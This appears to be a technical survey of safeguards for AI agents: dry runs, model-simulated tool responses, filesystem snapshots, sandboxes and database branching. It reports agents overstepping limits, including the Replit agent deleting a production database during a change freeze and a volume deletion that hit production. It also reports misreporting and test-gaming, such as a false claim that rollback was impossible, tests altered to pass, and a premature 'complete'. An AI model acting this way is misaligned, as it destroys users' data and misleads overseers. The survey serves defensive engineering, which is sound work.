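Patil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that online services should offer dry runs designed for agents. They pointed out that AWS and Kubernetes already let users test whether a request would succeed. They wanted services to also show the state that would result from an agent's action, so that the user could approve it before the service made it permanent. They did not test this proposal. Their own system, GoEx, mostly lets the agent act first and then gives the user a way to undo the action or limit its damage.

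Some newer tools offer dry runs designed with agents in mind, but these may not closely match a real run. InfoQ's *Google Workspace CLI* (2026) describes gws, a command-line tool that lets people and agents use Gmail, Google Drive and other Google services. The tool's documentation shows how to preview a chat message with `--dry-run`. According to Remote OpenClaw's *gws — Shared Reference*, which reproduces the tool's instructions for agents, this option checks the request locally without contacting Google. The agent therefore can't learn from the preview whether the chat room exists or whether the user may post there.

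*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a design closer to the 2024 proposal. Pan and Hou used their design for 85 tools in a company's software. Before a tool changes anything, a step called `preview_action` returns the expected differences in the data and a risk assessment. If the risk is high enough, the system waits for approval. The protocol lets some actions skip the preview, but tools that make irreversible or wide-ranging changes always require one.

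The system raises the risk by one level if an action affects more than ten items, and by another if the action can't be undone. These rules would flag both the faulty newsletter script and the correct one, since 200 and 3,800 deletions are both above ten. Someone who knows roughly what the number should be still has to check it.

An agent needs to know how much a dry run has checked. Agent-First CLI recommends that tools label a dry run as "syntax" if it only checks the request locally, or "state" if it also reads live data. If a tool can't simulate some effect, it should report `"unsimulated": true`. These labels would let a harness accept a syntax-only check for a minor edit but require a stronger check before a large deletion.

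A harness can also add a dry-run mode to tools that don't have one, but this requires identifying which tools make changes. MetaCPAN's *Claude::Agent::DryRun* documents an unofficial add-on for Anthropic's agent software. The add-on blocks the standard file-editing tools and shows what they would have done. By default, it lets custom tools run because it can't determine whether they change anything, so a "dry run" could send a real message or delete a real record. The documentation includes a warning not to treat the mode as a security barrier. Kubernetes handles the same situation more safely by refusing the dry run when a webhook's side effects are unknown.

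Tool makers could remove much of this uncertainty by declaring what each tool does. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) labels every tool in a simulated workplace as pure (it only calculates), read, write or destructive. During a dry run, a harness could run the pure and read tools and block all others, including any without a label. A false label would defeat this protection, which is a real risk because makers' labels often disagreed with Waghmare and Sufi's registry.

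## Language models that predict a tool's response

Many tools have no dry run. Suppose the newsletter's mailing service offers a `remove_subscribers` request that takes effect at once. The service can't preview the request, but an agent can have a language model simulate the service. The model reads the tool's description and the request, then writes a plausible response, such as "200 subscribers removed". The agent doesn't send the request to the service, so the subscriber list stays the same.

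A language model's prediction can look like the output of a dry run, but in a dry run the program itself computes the answer, often from real data. A model that hasn't seen a subscriber list, for example, makes up the number of subscribers it reports. A hand-written mock, which is code that returns responses a programmer prepared in advance, is predictable but covers only the cases the programmer thought of. A language model can respond to any request, but its response may be wrong or may change when the request is repeated.

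Salesforce's *agent preview*, a manual page for developers of customer-service agents, describes a simulated mode, in which a language model makes up the results of the agent's actions, and a live mode, which runs the actions. Simulation is the default, and the page recommends it when the code for the actions doesn't exist yet. Made-up results are enough to test whether the agent chooses the right action.

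Ruan, Dong and colleagues described an early system of this kind, ToolEmu, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). They built it to find dangerous behaviour in agents without building a test system for every tool. GPT-4 simulated the tools' responses, and one version of the simulator was designed to create situations in which an agent was likely to go wrong. A second model assessed whether the agent had caused harm. Human reviewers thought that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found could really happen. That is useful to a developer looking for risks, who can discard the rest. But the figure doesn't measure how many real failures the simulation misses, which someone deciding whether to run a particular command needs to know.

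### How Gecko rehearses a task

The check on arguments in Gecko, the system built by Zhang and colleagues, is only the first step of a longer rehearsal:

1. The agent proposes a tool call. If the arguments are invalid, Gecko returns an error.
2. If they are valid, a helper model writes a response that fits the tool's schema and agrees with earlier responses.
3. The helper updates a written estimate of the state. If a shopping cart held three apples and the agent removed one, the estimate now lists two.
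4. When the agent has finished, a judge model turns the user's request into a checklist and compares it with the calls, the responses and the estimated state.
5. If the judge finds a fault, the agent gets its failed attempt back with comments and tries again from the same starting state, so nothing is left over from the failure.
6. Once the judge accepts an attempt, Gecko adds that plan to the user's request, and the agent does the task with the real tools.

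In the last step, the agent has instructions to check simulated values against the real tools instead of copying them. If every rehearsal fails, it does the task anyway, without a plan. To serve as a safeguard, Gecko would therefore need an added rule that stops the agent in that case.

### How much the rehearsals helped

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on BFCLv3, a set of 3,633 tool-use tasks, and on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. The table gives the percentage of tasks that three of the models completed.

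| Model | BFCLv3 alone | BFCLv3 with Gecko | τ²-bench alone | τ²-bench with Gecko |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 76.93 | 84.62 | 54.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro (November 2025) | 79.97 | 85.19 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 75.63 | 81.11 | 85.5 | 87.9 |

On τ²-bench, the gain was smaller for the models that started with higher scores, so the strongest current models may gain less still.

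Extra computation doesn't explain the whole improvement. On BFCLv3's multi-turn tasks, GPT-4o completed 61.0% alone and 72.0% with Gecko. Taking a majority vote among five attempts used more computation than Gecko but reached only 66.0%. Gecko is also cheap in absolute terms. On a set of simple tasks, allowing up to three retries raised the average cost from about 1.0 to 2.6 cents and the average time from 7.5 to 18 seconds.

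Most of the benefit on the multi-turn tasks seems to come from the judge. When Zhang and colleagues removed its feedback and accepted any attempt that contained tool calls, the score fell to 61.5%, almost the same as without Gecko. They also examined 28 multi-turn tasks that the agent completed only after rehearsing. Of the original attempts, 16 had incomplete plans, 12 had wrong arguments and nine used the wrong tool; some had more than one of these mistakes. A judge can often find such mistakes by comparing the plan with the request, even if the simulated responses aren't quite right.

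To test the judge, the researchers gave it attempts that the benchmark's own evaluator had already marked. It recognised 96.7% of the successful attempts when the responses came from real tools and 91.3% when they were simulated. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both conditions. Simulation therefore made the judge reject more good plans without making it accept more bad ones, though it accepted one failed attempt in eight either way. If 61 of 100 plans are correct, as with GPT-4o alone, a judge using simulated responses would accept about 56 of the correct plans and five of the 39 wrong ones, so about one accepted plan in 12 would be wrong.

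### Imagining a web page before clicking

Agents that use websites especially need predictions, because a click may place an order and few sites offer a dry run. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, an agent that proposes several actions, discards the irrelevant ones and has a language model predict how each of the others would change the page. It uses another prompt to score each predicted result by whether it completes the task, makes progress or does neither. The agent then takes the highest-scoring action, looks at the real page and repeats the process.

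With GPT-4o, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 17.6% to 23.6% on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites, and from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks on live sites. An agent that actually tried the different paths reached 26.2% on VisualWebArena, but took four to five times as long as WebDreamer. It also had to reset the website to go back, which is impossible on a live site. Predicting two or three steps ahead helped less than predicting one, because the model began to propose clicks on things that weren't on the predicted page.

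*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) measured how well such descriptions match reality. A judge model read a description of the page that an action would produce and chose which of two real pages matched it. One was the true result, and the other came from a different action on the same starting page. With descriptions by GPT-4o, the judge was right in 49.4% of cases, no better than chance. It was right in 74.5% of cases with descriptions by the small model that Gu and colleagues had trained to predict pages, and in 80.8% with descriptions by a new model trained on this matching task.

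The result for GPT-4o is puzzling because its predictions helped WebDreamer. The judge saw neither the starting page nor the action, which may explain the result, since a vague description could fail the test and still be useful to the agent. In WebDreamer, GPT-4o also did slightly better than the small trained model, which suggests that the matching test is an imperfect measure of usefulness.

The new model's predictions helped too. On another set of web tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 13.9% of the time when it proposed one action at each step, 21.8% when it chose among five, and 28.5% when it also saw the predicted results. More than half of the improvement came from having several actions to choose from, which requires no simulation.

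### Correct replies with the wrong state

A language model simulating a tool can predict the right reply but the wrong effect. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a tool's code, the exact state before a call and the call itself, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and the new state. The models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but when it changed something they got the whole new state right only 10% to 23% of the time, or 19% to 25% with extended reasoning.

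Accuracy fell sharply when a call changed several things. In a larger test with 100 calls for each number of changes, the models were right in 53% to 81% of cases with one change and 1% to 6% with five. In the original test, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong on a call with three or more changes. An agent that reads only the reply can't notice such an error, and any later step that depends on the state may go wrong.

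The scoring makes the models look worse than they would be in practice, because one wrong value makes the whole state count as wrong, and some values, such as the time at which the tool ran, cannot be known in advance. But many errors were substantial. One model replied that a task was "already completed" when the state it had received listed the task as in progress. Four models rejected three valid wildlife observations, wrongly claiming either that the latitudes were invalid or that the observations were duplicates "within 1 minute" of each other, when they were more than 11 days apart.

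The models in this test also had more information than they would have about most outside services, whose code and data are private. Anyone who has both can run the code on a copy of the data, which is more reliable than asking a model to predict the result.

### Facts a simulator can't know

Suppose a staging system and production share a storage volume, and an agent plans to delete the volume to repair staging. The tool's description explains how to delete a volume, and the user's request mentions only staging. A simulator with only this information will probably report that the deletion succeeded. The estimated state will then list the staging volume as gone, and the judge will find every item on its checklist complete. Neither the estimated state nor the checklist will mention production. The agent in the PocketOS incident guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, and a simulator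 with the same information would have had no basis for predicting otherwise.

A more capable model might warn that volumes are sometimes shared, but it couldn't determine whether this one was. Gecko makes such a warning even less likely, because Zhang and colleagues instruct the helper model to report success for changes unless they contradict the known state, and to "not invent conflicts". If the agent requests a record that isn't in the estimated state, the helper must make up a realistic one instead of reporting that it doesn't exist. These rules stop imaginary obstacles from blocking good plans, as in the wildlife example, but they also hide any real obstacle that the simulator has no information about.

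In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same model usually served as agent, helper and judge. *EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains a single model to alternate between acting and simulating the tool's responses, so that it can rehearse before one real attempt. This approach needs no separate simulator, but a model that misclassifies an action as safe is likely to predict a safe result too.

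Simulated people can also be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 language models playing customers and found that the simulated customers inflated agents' success rates.

The best remedy is to look up the missing facts. Gecko has a hybrid mode that runs read-only tools for real and simulates only the tools that change something. On τ²-bench, GPT-5-mini completed 65.3% of tasks alone, 67.4% with every tool simulated and 71.8% in the hybrid mode, so about two thirds of the gain depended on real data. The hybrid mode is safe only if the tools it runs are read-only, which their labels don't guarantee. The agent also has to request information that would reveal the danger, such as which systems use the volume, and not just the volume's size.

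Another approach is to replay recorded responses. The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) looks for an earlier call with the same meaning and returns the real tool's recorded output. If the new call differs in a minor detail, such as the file format, a model adapts that output. If nothing matches, the simulator returns an error. Of the responses that reached the agent, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones. This limits how much the model can make up, but a recording made before the two systems began to share a volume would still be wrong.

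Tests of simulators can miss this weakness. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools, written as code, with real ones. To make the comparison fair, it first reconstructed the real tool's state and loaded it into the simulator. This is a sensible way to test whether the simulator follows the right rules, but an agent about to act on a real system may have no such state to load.

### When a wrong prediction is worse than none

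*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of systems that stand in for the real world, warns that confidently wrong ones "can be worse than none". This can happen when a prediction replaces a better check. In the earlier example, an action has a 2% chance of causing a $50,000 loss. If a human reviewer catches half of the harmful errors, the expected loss is $500. If the team drops the review because a simulator catches 30% of those errors, the expected loss rises to $700. Using both would reduce it to $350, provided that they miss errors independently and the reviewer doesn't become less careful after seeing a simulated success.

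A wrong prediction also does harm when it persuades an agent to act. An agent that doesn't know who uses a volume might stop and ask before deleting it. If it receives a convincing message that the deletion affected only staging, it may go ahead.

Even accurate predictions don't necessarily help agents. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try actions in an exact copy of a game or other simulated environment before acting. Average success fell for six models, rose by one or two percentage points for two and stayed the same for one. Forcing the models to simulate made the results worse. Agents often misread the predictions or kept planning without making progress. The models included GPT-5 and Llama 4, and newer models may use predictions better.

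Qian and colleagues found that agents answering questions about images tended to use a video generator's predictions to confirm a single guess. The generator could produce a plausible scene that agreed with a wrong guess. The researchers recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them, much as WebDreamer does with clicks.

A simulator that wrongly predicts success is more dangerous than one that wrongly predicts failure. A false failure makes the agent spend a few seconds on another attempt or ask an unnecessary question, while a false success may lead it to delete a production database. A harness can therefore use a simulated failure as a reason to revise the plan, but it shouldn't treat a simulated success as permission for an irreversible action. It should also label every simulated response as invented, so that neither the agent nor a reviewer mistakes it for the result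 of a dry run.

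## Temporary copies of files and running programs

A language model that simulates a command has to guess at anything it hasn't seen, such as the contents of a subscriber file. A harness can avoid guessing by running the real command on a temporary copy of the files. The agent or its user then checks what changed and either applies the changes to the originals or throws the copy away. This also tests steps that a dry run skips, such as writing a file.

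How closely the trial matches the real run depends on what the copy includes. If the copy lacks a file that the command needs, the trial may fail even though the real command would work. If it contains links to the original files, as the options developer's test copy did, the trial can destroy those files.

### Four kinds of copy

A full copy duplicates every file in a folder. It is simple and includes work that the user hasn't committed to Git, but larger folders take more time and disk space to copy.

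A Git worktree is an additional working folder attached to an existing Git repository. Git's manual suggests creating a throwaway worktree for experiments. Git fills it with the files from one commit, so it lacks uncommitted edits and any files that the project's settings exclude from Git, which often include passwords and installed libraries. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code therefore recommends setting up the project again in each new worktree, for example by installing its libraries. Users can also add a `.worktreeinclude` file to have excluded files copied automatically.

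A worktree is only partly separate from the main project, because all the worktrees of a repository share its branches (parallel lines of work) and, by default, its settings. An agent that deletes an old branch during a trial deletes it from the main project too.

Copy-on-write makes a copy immediately by sharing the original data and duplicating only the parts that later change. A filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and finds files, can do this for one folder or a whole disk. It can also keep a snapshot, a saved state that can be restored.

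A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A snapshot of one can preserve running programs as well as files, although some tools save only the machine's memory and require a separate tool to save the disk.

The times in this table come from a comparison by Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*.

| Copy | What it preserves | What it misses | Time to make |
|---|---|---|---|
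| Full copy | Every file in the folder | Files elsewhere, running programs | 0.1–10 seconds |
| Git worktree | The files in one commit | Uncommitted and excluded files, running programs | 0.1–1 second |
| Copy-on-write snapshot of a filesystem | Every file on that filesystem | Running programs | 0.01–0.1 seconds |
| Virtual-machine snapshot | Running programs, and usually files | Everything outside the machine | 0.2–2 seconds |

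A full copy or a worktree doesn't stop a command from changing files elsewhere on the computer, so the harness also needs a sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's checkpoints don't track files changed by shell commands. OpenDev's undo log didn't track them either.

### One file change in a layered filesystem

OverlayFS, part of Linux, combines two folders, a lower layer and an upper layer, into one view. Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem* that programs see the lower layer's files except where the upper layer has a file of the same name. All changes go to the upper layer, so the lower one stays as it was.

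Suppose the agent has fixed the reversed condition in the newsletter script, but the line that writes the file, which the dry run skipped, is still faulty. For a trial run, the harness uses the real folder as the lower layer, adds an empty upper layer and blocks outgoing email.

1. The script reads `subscribers.txt`. The upper layer has no such file, so OverlayFS supplies the one from the lower layer, with 4,000 addresses.
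2. The script opens the file for writing. OverlayFS creates a copy in the upper layer, with the same owner and permissions, and gives the script that copy.
3. Opening the file empties the copy, and the write then fails. The original still has 4,000 addresses.
4. The harness compares the layers and reports that `subscribers.txt` would shrink to zero bytes.
5. The agent aborts the trial, and the harness deletes the upper layer.

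The agent corrects the line and repeats the trial with a new upper layer. This time the copy has 3,800 addresses, and the script stops at the blocked mailing step. After checking that the right 200 addresses were removed, the user can have the harness commit the change by replacing the original file with the copy they reviewed.

When a program deletes a file in the merged view, OverlayFS keeps the original in the lower layer and hides it with a marker in the upper layer, called a whiteout. When the harness commits the trial, it has to delete the original of every file that has a whiteout.

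OverlayFS doesn't allow changes to the lower layer while it is in use. If the organisation's website adds a subscriber to the real file during the trial, the behaviour of the merged view is undefined. Committing the 3,800 addresses would also erase the new subscriber. A harness can avoid the undefined behaviour by using a frozen copy as the lower layer, and avoid erasing the subscriber by checking, before the commit, that the real file hasn't changed.

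Copy-on-write can also be slow for large files, because OverlayFS normally copies the whole file when a program first opens it for writing. Adding one line to a 10-gigabyte log could mean copying all 10 gigabytes. Some filesystems can share parts of a file, so OverlayFS copies only the blocks that change, typically 4 kilobytes each.

### Rolling back when a command fails

A harness could decide automatically whether to keep a change. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a program that runs commands on a safe list immediately and blocks those on a dangerous list. Before running any other command, it copies the whole project folder. If the command ends with an error code, the program restores the copy. Otherwise, it deletes the copy and keeps the changes.

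This rule would catch the newsletter script's faulty write, because Python reports an error when the write fails. It would not catch the reversed condition, because a script that deletes the wrong 3,800 people's addresses still finishes normally, and the program would then delete the only remaining copy of them. The command also runs on the original folder, with the copy as a backup, so other people and programs can be affected by a bad change until the program reverses it.

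Yan tested ten scenarios, half with valid commands and half with errors, conflicts or destructive logic. The program blocked all 20 commands from its list of dangerous ones and rolled back all 20 failures. These results show that the program followed its rules, but not how many harmful commands those rules would fail to block. The agent ran on a model with about 26 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the models in commercial coding agents have.

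Copying the 250-megabyte folder added about 1.8 seconds to each command. Yan reports this as a 14.5% overhead, but the average time to install a software package rose from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of 39%. The delay is still short compared with the time a person would need to repair the folder, though it would grow with the size of the project.

### How YoloFS holds back changes

Zhong and colleagues built the filesystem YoloFS after studying 290 reports of lost and leaked files. The agent's commands run on a view of the whole disk, so YoloFS also captures changes outside the project folder. It stages every change, so the agent sees the new version while the real files stay the same. The user can commit the changes, abort them or leave them for later. The agent can't commit or abort them, because the filesystem rejects such requests from any program running inside the agent's view.

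YoloFS stores the contents of changed files separately from their names and locations. When an agent renames a 2-gigabyte video, YoloFS only records that the new name refers to the old file, and moves the file if the user commits. OverlayFS copies the whole video to its upper layer.

YoloFS also keeps a journal of each change, which it can use to work out the net effect of a session. Suppose a folder contains files x, y and z. The agent rewrites x, deletes y, renames x to y, and then renames the folder. The review shows a renamed folder in which x is gone and y has new contents, so the user doesn't have to work this out from the separate steps. YoloFS never copies z.

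By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. A snapshot is only a marker in the journal. When the agent next changes a file it has already staged, YoloFS writes a new version and keeps the old one.

Changes made after a snapshot remain available when the agent returns to it. The agent can restore them if going back was a mistake, and the user can inspect them. If an agent runs a malicious program and then undoes its effects, the user still has a record of what the program did.

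Staging can't undo a program reading a secret, so YoloFS also has rules about which files a program may read. By default, it pauses a command that tries to open a file in the user's home folder and asks the user for permission. The prompt names the file, so the user doesn't have to guess what a build command such as `cargo build` might read. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

### Testing YoloFS on hidden damage

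Zhong and colleagues created 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. A code formatter, for example, also deleted documentation. In three projects the damaging code was in a script that the agent could easily read, and in three it was in a compiled program. In the other five it was hidden behind a series of files that called one another. The researchers gave Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an ordinary request such as running the formatter, and didn't tell it to look for damage.

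Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects. In the other, it took the compiled program apart and asked the user before going further. OpenAI's Codex couldn't run the commands in its sandbox, so it asked for permission to run them outside. Its requests showed the commands but not the damage.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and restored the earlier snapshot in eight of the eleven projects. For example, when a linter deleted two files, the agent found this unusual and restored the snapshot. In the other three projects, the agent accepted the damage, but the changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

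Those three changes looked proper to the agent because they fitted the purpose of the command:

- A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent mentioned the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment.
- An installation script replaced the project's settings with standard production values. The agent thought that these were safe and to be expected when installing software.
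- A program for repairing settings changed two settings files. The agent read both and took the changes for the repairs it had asked for.

In these failures, the agent could see from the list of changes what had happened, but not whether the user wanted to keep the old source folder or settings. It could have learned that only from the user or from more detailed instructions. Hidden code doesn't explain the failures, because the deployment script was readable and the agent caught the damage from two of the three compiled programs.

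The experiment shows that agents can use information about a command's effects, but the success rate of eight in 11 may not apply to larger projects. The test projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so two missing files were easy to notice, while a real build can change thousands of files. The researchers also counted the other three cases as correctable without testing whether real users would notice the damage in a review.

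### Fewer prompts on routine tasks

The researchers also tested whether YoloFS reduced the number of interruptions. They gave the agents 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, moving or deleting a file. Some files were inside the project folder, and others were outside it or behind a link. A program answered the permission prompts and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could.

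Claude Code needed 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. It completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without. Most of the reduction in interactions came from work inside the project folder, where prompts fell from 0.8 per task to zero. Outside the folder, they fell only from 1.1 to 0.9.

The count includes permission prompts but not the review at the end. If a user reviewed the changes after each of these tiny tasks, YoloFS would need more interactions than Claude Code alone. In a session with hundreds of commands, one review would add very little. Codex also averaged 0.4 interactions, because it lets commands change project files in its sandbox and asks only when a command must run outside it. But Codex doesn't hold those changes back for review, so it doesn't offer the same protection as YoloFS.

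In a test based on real work on Linux's code, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary filesystem except for the 3.5 seconds it took at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. A version of the same workflow built on OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS. OverlayFS needs another layer for each snapshot, and in a separate test it failed after about 50 snapshots, which is too few for many agent sessions if the harness saves one after every command.

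### Restoring files and memory together

A filesystem snapshot doesn't restore the memory of running programs. Suppose a program loads a subscriber list into memory and saves it to disk every five minutes. An agent uses the program to delete the wrong subscribers, notices the mistake and restores the file from the snapshot. The program still has the wrong list in memory, so its next save overwrites the restored file.

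If a sandbox restores only a program's memory, the program may rely on files that the agent has since changed or deleted. DeltaBox, a sandbox by Dong and colleagues, therefore saves and restores files and memory together. It saves them when the agent has finished one action and is waiting for the model to choose the next, so that neither is changing during the save.

To save the state, DeltaBox does the following:

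1. The running program makes a duplicate of itself, an operation called a fork. The duplicate initially shares the original's memory, and the operating system copies a section only when one of them changes it.
2. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and keeps it as a template.
3. If any files have changed, DeltaBox makes the current upper layer read-only and adds an empty layer above it for later changes.
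4. In the background, it also saves the program's memory to disk in case it later has to discard the template.

To return to that state, DeltaBox stops the current program, switches back to the saved file layers and forks the template. The new program continues from the moment of the save, with the matching files. This is fast because DeltaBox doesn't have to copy all the memory or restart the virtual machine. In the tests, an average step changed only about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the file data.

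Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with five other ways to save and restore both files and memory, using recorded attempts by agents to repair real software projects. E2B and CubeSandbox are sandboxes based on virtual machines, Firecracker is a program that runs small virtual machines, and CRIU saves running Linux programs to disk.

| Method | Average time to save (ms) | Average time to restore (ms) |
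|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 | 1.86 |
| CRIU and copied files | 568 | 610 |
| CubeSandbox | 840 | 644 |
| E2B | 1,072 | 425 |
| Firecracker and a disk snapshot | 648 | 2,568 |
| Copied files and repeated commands | 313 | 14,221 |

DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds of work didn't delay the agent, because it happened while the model was still producing its reply. That figure excludes the background save to disk. When DeltaBox had discarded the template, restoring from disk took 9.29 milliseconds on average.

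This speed matters most when an agent tries many possible next steps and keeps returning to earlier states. The recorded searches averaged about 26 saves and 28 restores each. Saving and restoring took 41.5% of the total time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, compared with 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. An agent that rarely goes back has less to gain. Even at E2B's speed, saving after each of 200 commands would add only about three and a half minutes.

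DeltaBox is faster partly because it saves less than a whole machine. It doesn't restore the operating system or any files outside the task's project folder. If an agent changes a system setting, returning to an earlier state leaves the new setting in place, whereas a full virtual-machine snapshot would restore the old one.

Saved templates also use memory. Without limits, DeltaBox's memory use grew to 4.7 times its starting level within 28 saves. The system can limit the number of templates and delete states that the search can no longer return to. It can also skip the save after a command that only reads files and repeat that command later if necessary.

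Agents can use the same mechanism to clean up after tests. Running a project's tests often leaves temporary files and other changes that could affect the next run. DeltaBox can save the state before the tests, record their results and then restore that state.

### Trying several solutions at once

If an agent has three ideas for fixing a fault, it can try them in parallel on separate copies. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a filesystem built for this. BranchFS freezes the original folder and gives each attempt a private copy-on-write layer, called a branch, so that attempts can edit the same files without affecting each other.

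The first attempt to succeed, for example by passing the project's tests, commits its changes to the original folder. BranchFS then invalidates the other branches, because they started from a version that no longer exists and could overwrite the committed changes. A failed attempt can abort without affecting the others. Branches can have branches of their own, so an agent can try two versions of one idea and commit the better one to the parent branch before deciding between the main ideas.

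Creating a branch in BranchFS took less than 0.35 milliseconds, whether the original folder contained 100 files or 10,000. Committing changes took about 0.3 milliseconds for one kilobyte and 2.1 milliseconds for one megabyte. These were small tests, however, and when Zhong and colleagues ran BranchFS on their Linux workload, it added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug.

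Choosing the first success is sensible only if the test for success is good. Some of the agents in the 290 reports had changed the tests to make them pass instead of repairing the program. An agent that did this might well finish before one making a proper repair, and BranchFS would then discard the better work. Wang and Zheng's software library also has a mode that waits for all attempts to finish and commits the one with the highest score. This avoids rewarding speed, but the result still depends on the quality of the scoring.

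BranchFS can't merge branches. If one attempt repairs the login page and another repairs the search page, the agent has to choose one and redo the other repair. The lack of merging simplifies the commit and suits trying alternative solutions to a single problem, but it works poorly when a large job is split across branches.

BranchFS isolates only files. Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux function that would also isolate running programs and stop those of the losing attempts, but they haven't built it. The file isolation also fails if a branch contains a symbolic link with a full path to somewhere outside the branch, because a program that follows the link reaches the real file.

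### When source files are enough

A full snapshot preserves everything on a machine, but an agent may need only part of it. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) tested whether an agent that fails a task should continue from a snapshot of its earlier work or start again. Graviet works for Daytona, which makes the sandboxes used in the study.

The researchers chose five programming tasks of medium difficulty and ran each five times with Claude Haiku 4.5. Every run had a limit of one million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Within that limit, an agent could make three independent attempts with fresh starts, or one attempt with snapshots and up to two continuations from promising points in it. The agents solved the task in 17 of 25 runs with fresh starts and in only six with snapshots.

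The snapshots worked correctly, but they preserved mistakes as well as progress. An agent continuing from a snapshot often kept editing a plausible but wrong solution instead of reconsidering it. It also had the saved state of the machine but not the previous agent's understanding of it. One continuation used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000. Choosing which point to return to was also hard, because an agent can edit many files without making progress.

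On one task, saving the source files was enough. When the researchers restored only the changes recorded by Git, or repeated the earlier commands, the agent succeeded in all four runs. Runs that continued from full snapshots of the same task often ran out of budget.

The result was different in a task the researchers built around a database stored outside the Git repository. They saved the state partway through and gave each new agent 200,000 tokens to finish. Agents that started from a full snapshot succeeded in four of five runs. Those that started over, or received only the changes recorded by Git, failed every time. In the one failed run with a full snapshot, the agent had the database but declared the task complete without making the last change to it.

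Saving only the source files is enough when they contain all the useful progress, or when the agent can quickly recreate the rest. An agent that has only edited code can use a worktree or a saved list of changes. If it has also installed software, filled a database or started a service, the harness has to save those too or set them up again.

The agent in this experiment may not have needed a snapshot of the whole machine. The database was in SQLite, which keeps its data in an ordinary file, so copying that file along with the source code might have worked just as well. Graviet and Shah didn't test this. The study also used only one model and a handful of tasks, which is too few to show how often full snapshots are worth the trouble.

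## Temporary copies of databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days the agent deleted the app's production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, but this didn't restrict the agent's access. He hadn't realised that the app used a single database for both development and live data.

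The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data anyway. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson credited the company's checkpoints for the recovery and said that the agent had "hallucinated" the claim. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says that a checkpoint saves an app's connected databases along with its code. A user who trusted the agent might have given up on data that was still there, so a restore is worth trying even when the agent says it won't work.

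Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. In a post quoted by The Stack, he wrote that Replit had begun that weekend to separate development databases from production ones. According to Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025), a list of product changes, the agent could by then consult Replit's documentation, which describes the restore function. According to the documentation, the agent now can't modify a production database.

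Some older apps still shared data long afterwards. On Replit's earlier system, copying an app also copied the address of its database, so the original and the copy wrote to the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026.

### Why a database is harder to copy than a folder

Keeping development and production databases separate protects live data, but a development database may be a poor place to test a change. According to Atomic Object's *Preview Environments with Neon’s Database Branching*, trial versions of an app may get an empty database or a small, hand-maintained set of test data. A change that works on 20 invented customers can fail on 50,000 real ones, so a realistic trial needs a copy of the production data.

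Production databases are often large, and restoring one from a backup can take hours. The data also changes during the copying. Suppose a bank moves $100 from account A to account B while a program copies the files. If the program copies A before the transfer and B after it, the copy has the $100 in both accounts, which was never true of the original.

Stopping all changes during the copy avoids this problem but interrupts the service. PostgreSQL's built-in cloning, for example, requires everyone else to disconnect from the original first. Even a perfect copy starts to go out of date immediately because customers keep using the original. The copy also contains customers' names, addresses and payments, which a folder of code usually doesn't.

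### What a branch shares with its parent

Branching applies copy-on-write to a database. A branch is a named copy that can change independently of its parent but shares the data that neither has changed. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition.

Suppose the 4,000 newsletter subscribers are in a database that stores them in four blocks, A to D. An agent creates a branch and corrects an address in block B, and then the website changes an address in block D of the live database:

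| Event | Live database | Branch | Blocks on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent creates the branch | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| The agent changes B on the branch | A, B, C, D | A, B2, C, D | 5 |
| The website changes D | A, B, C, D2 | A, B2, C, D | 6 |

The old block D stays on disk because the branch still needs it. Neither side sees the other's change.

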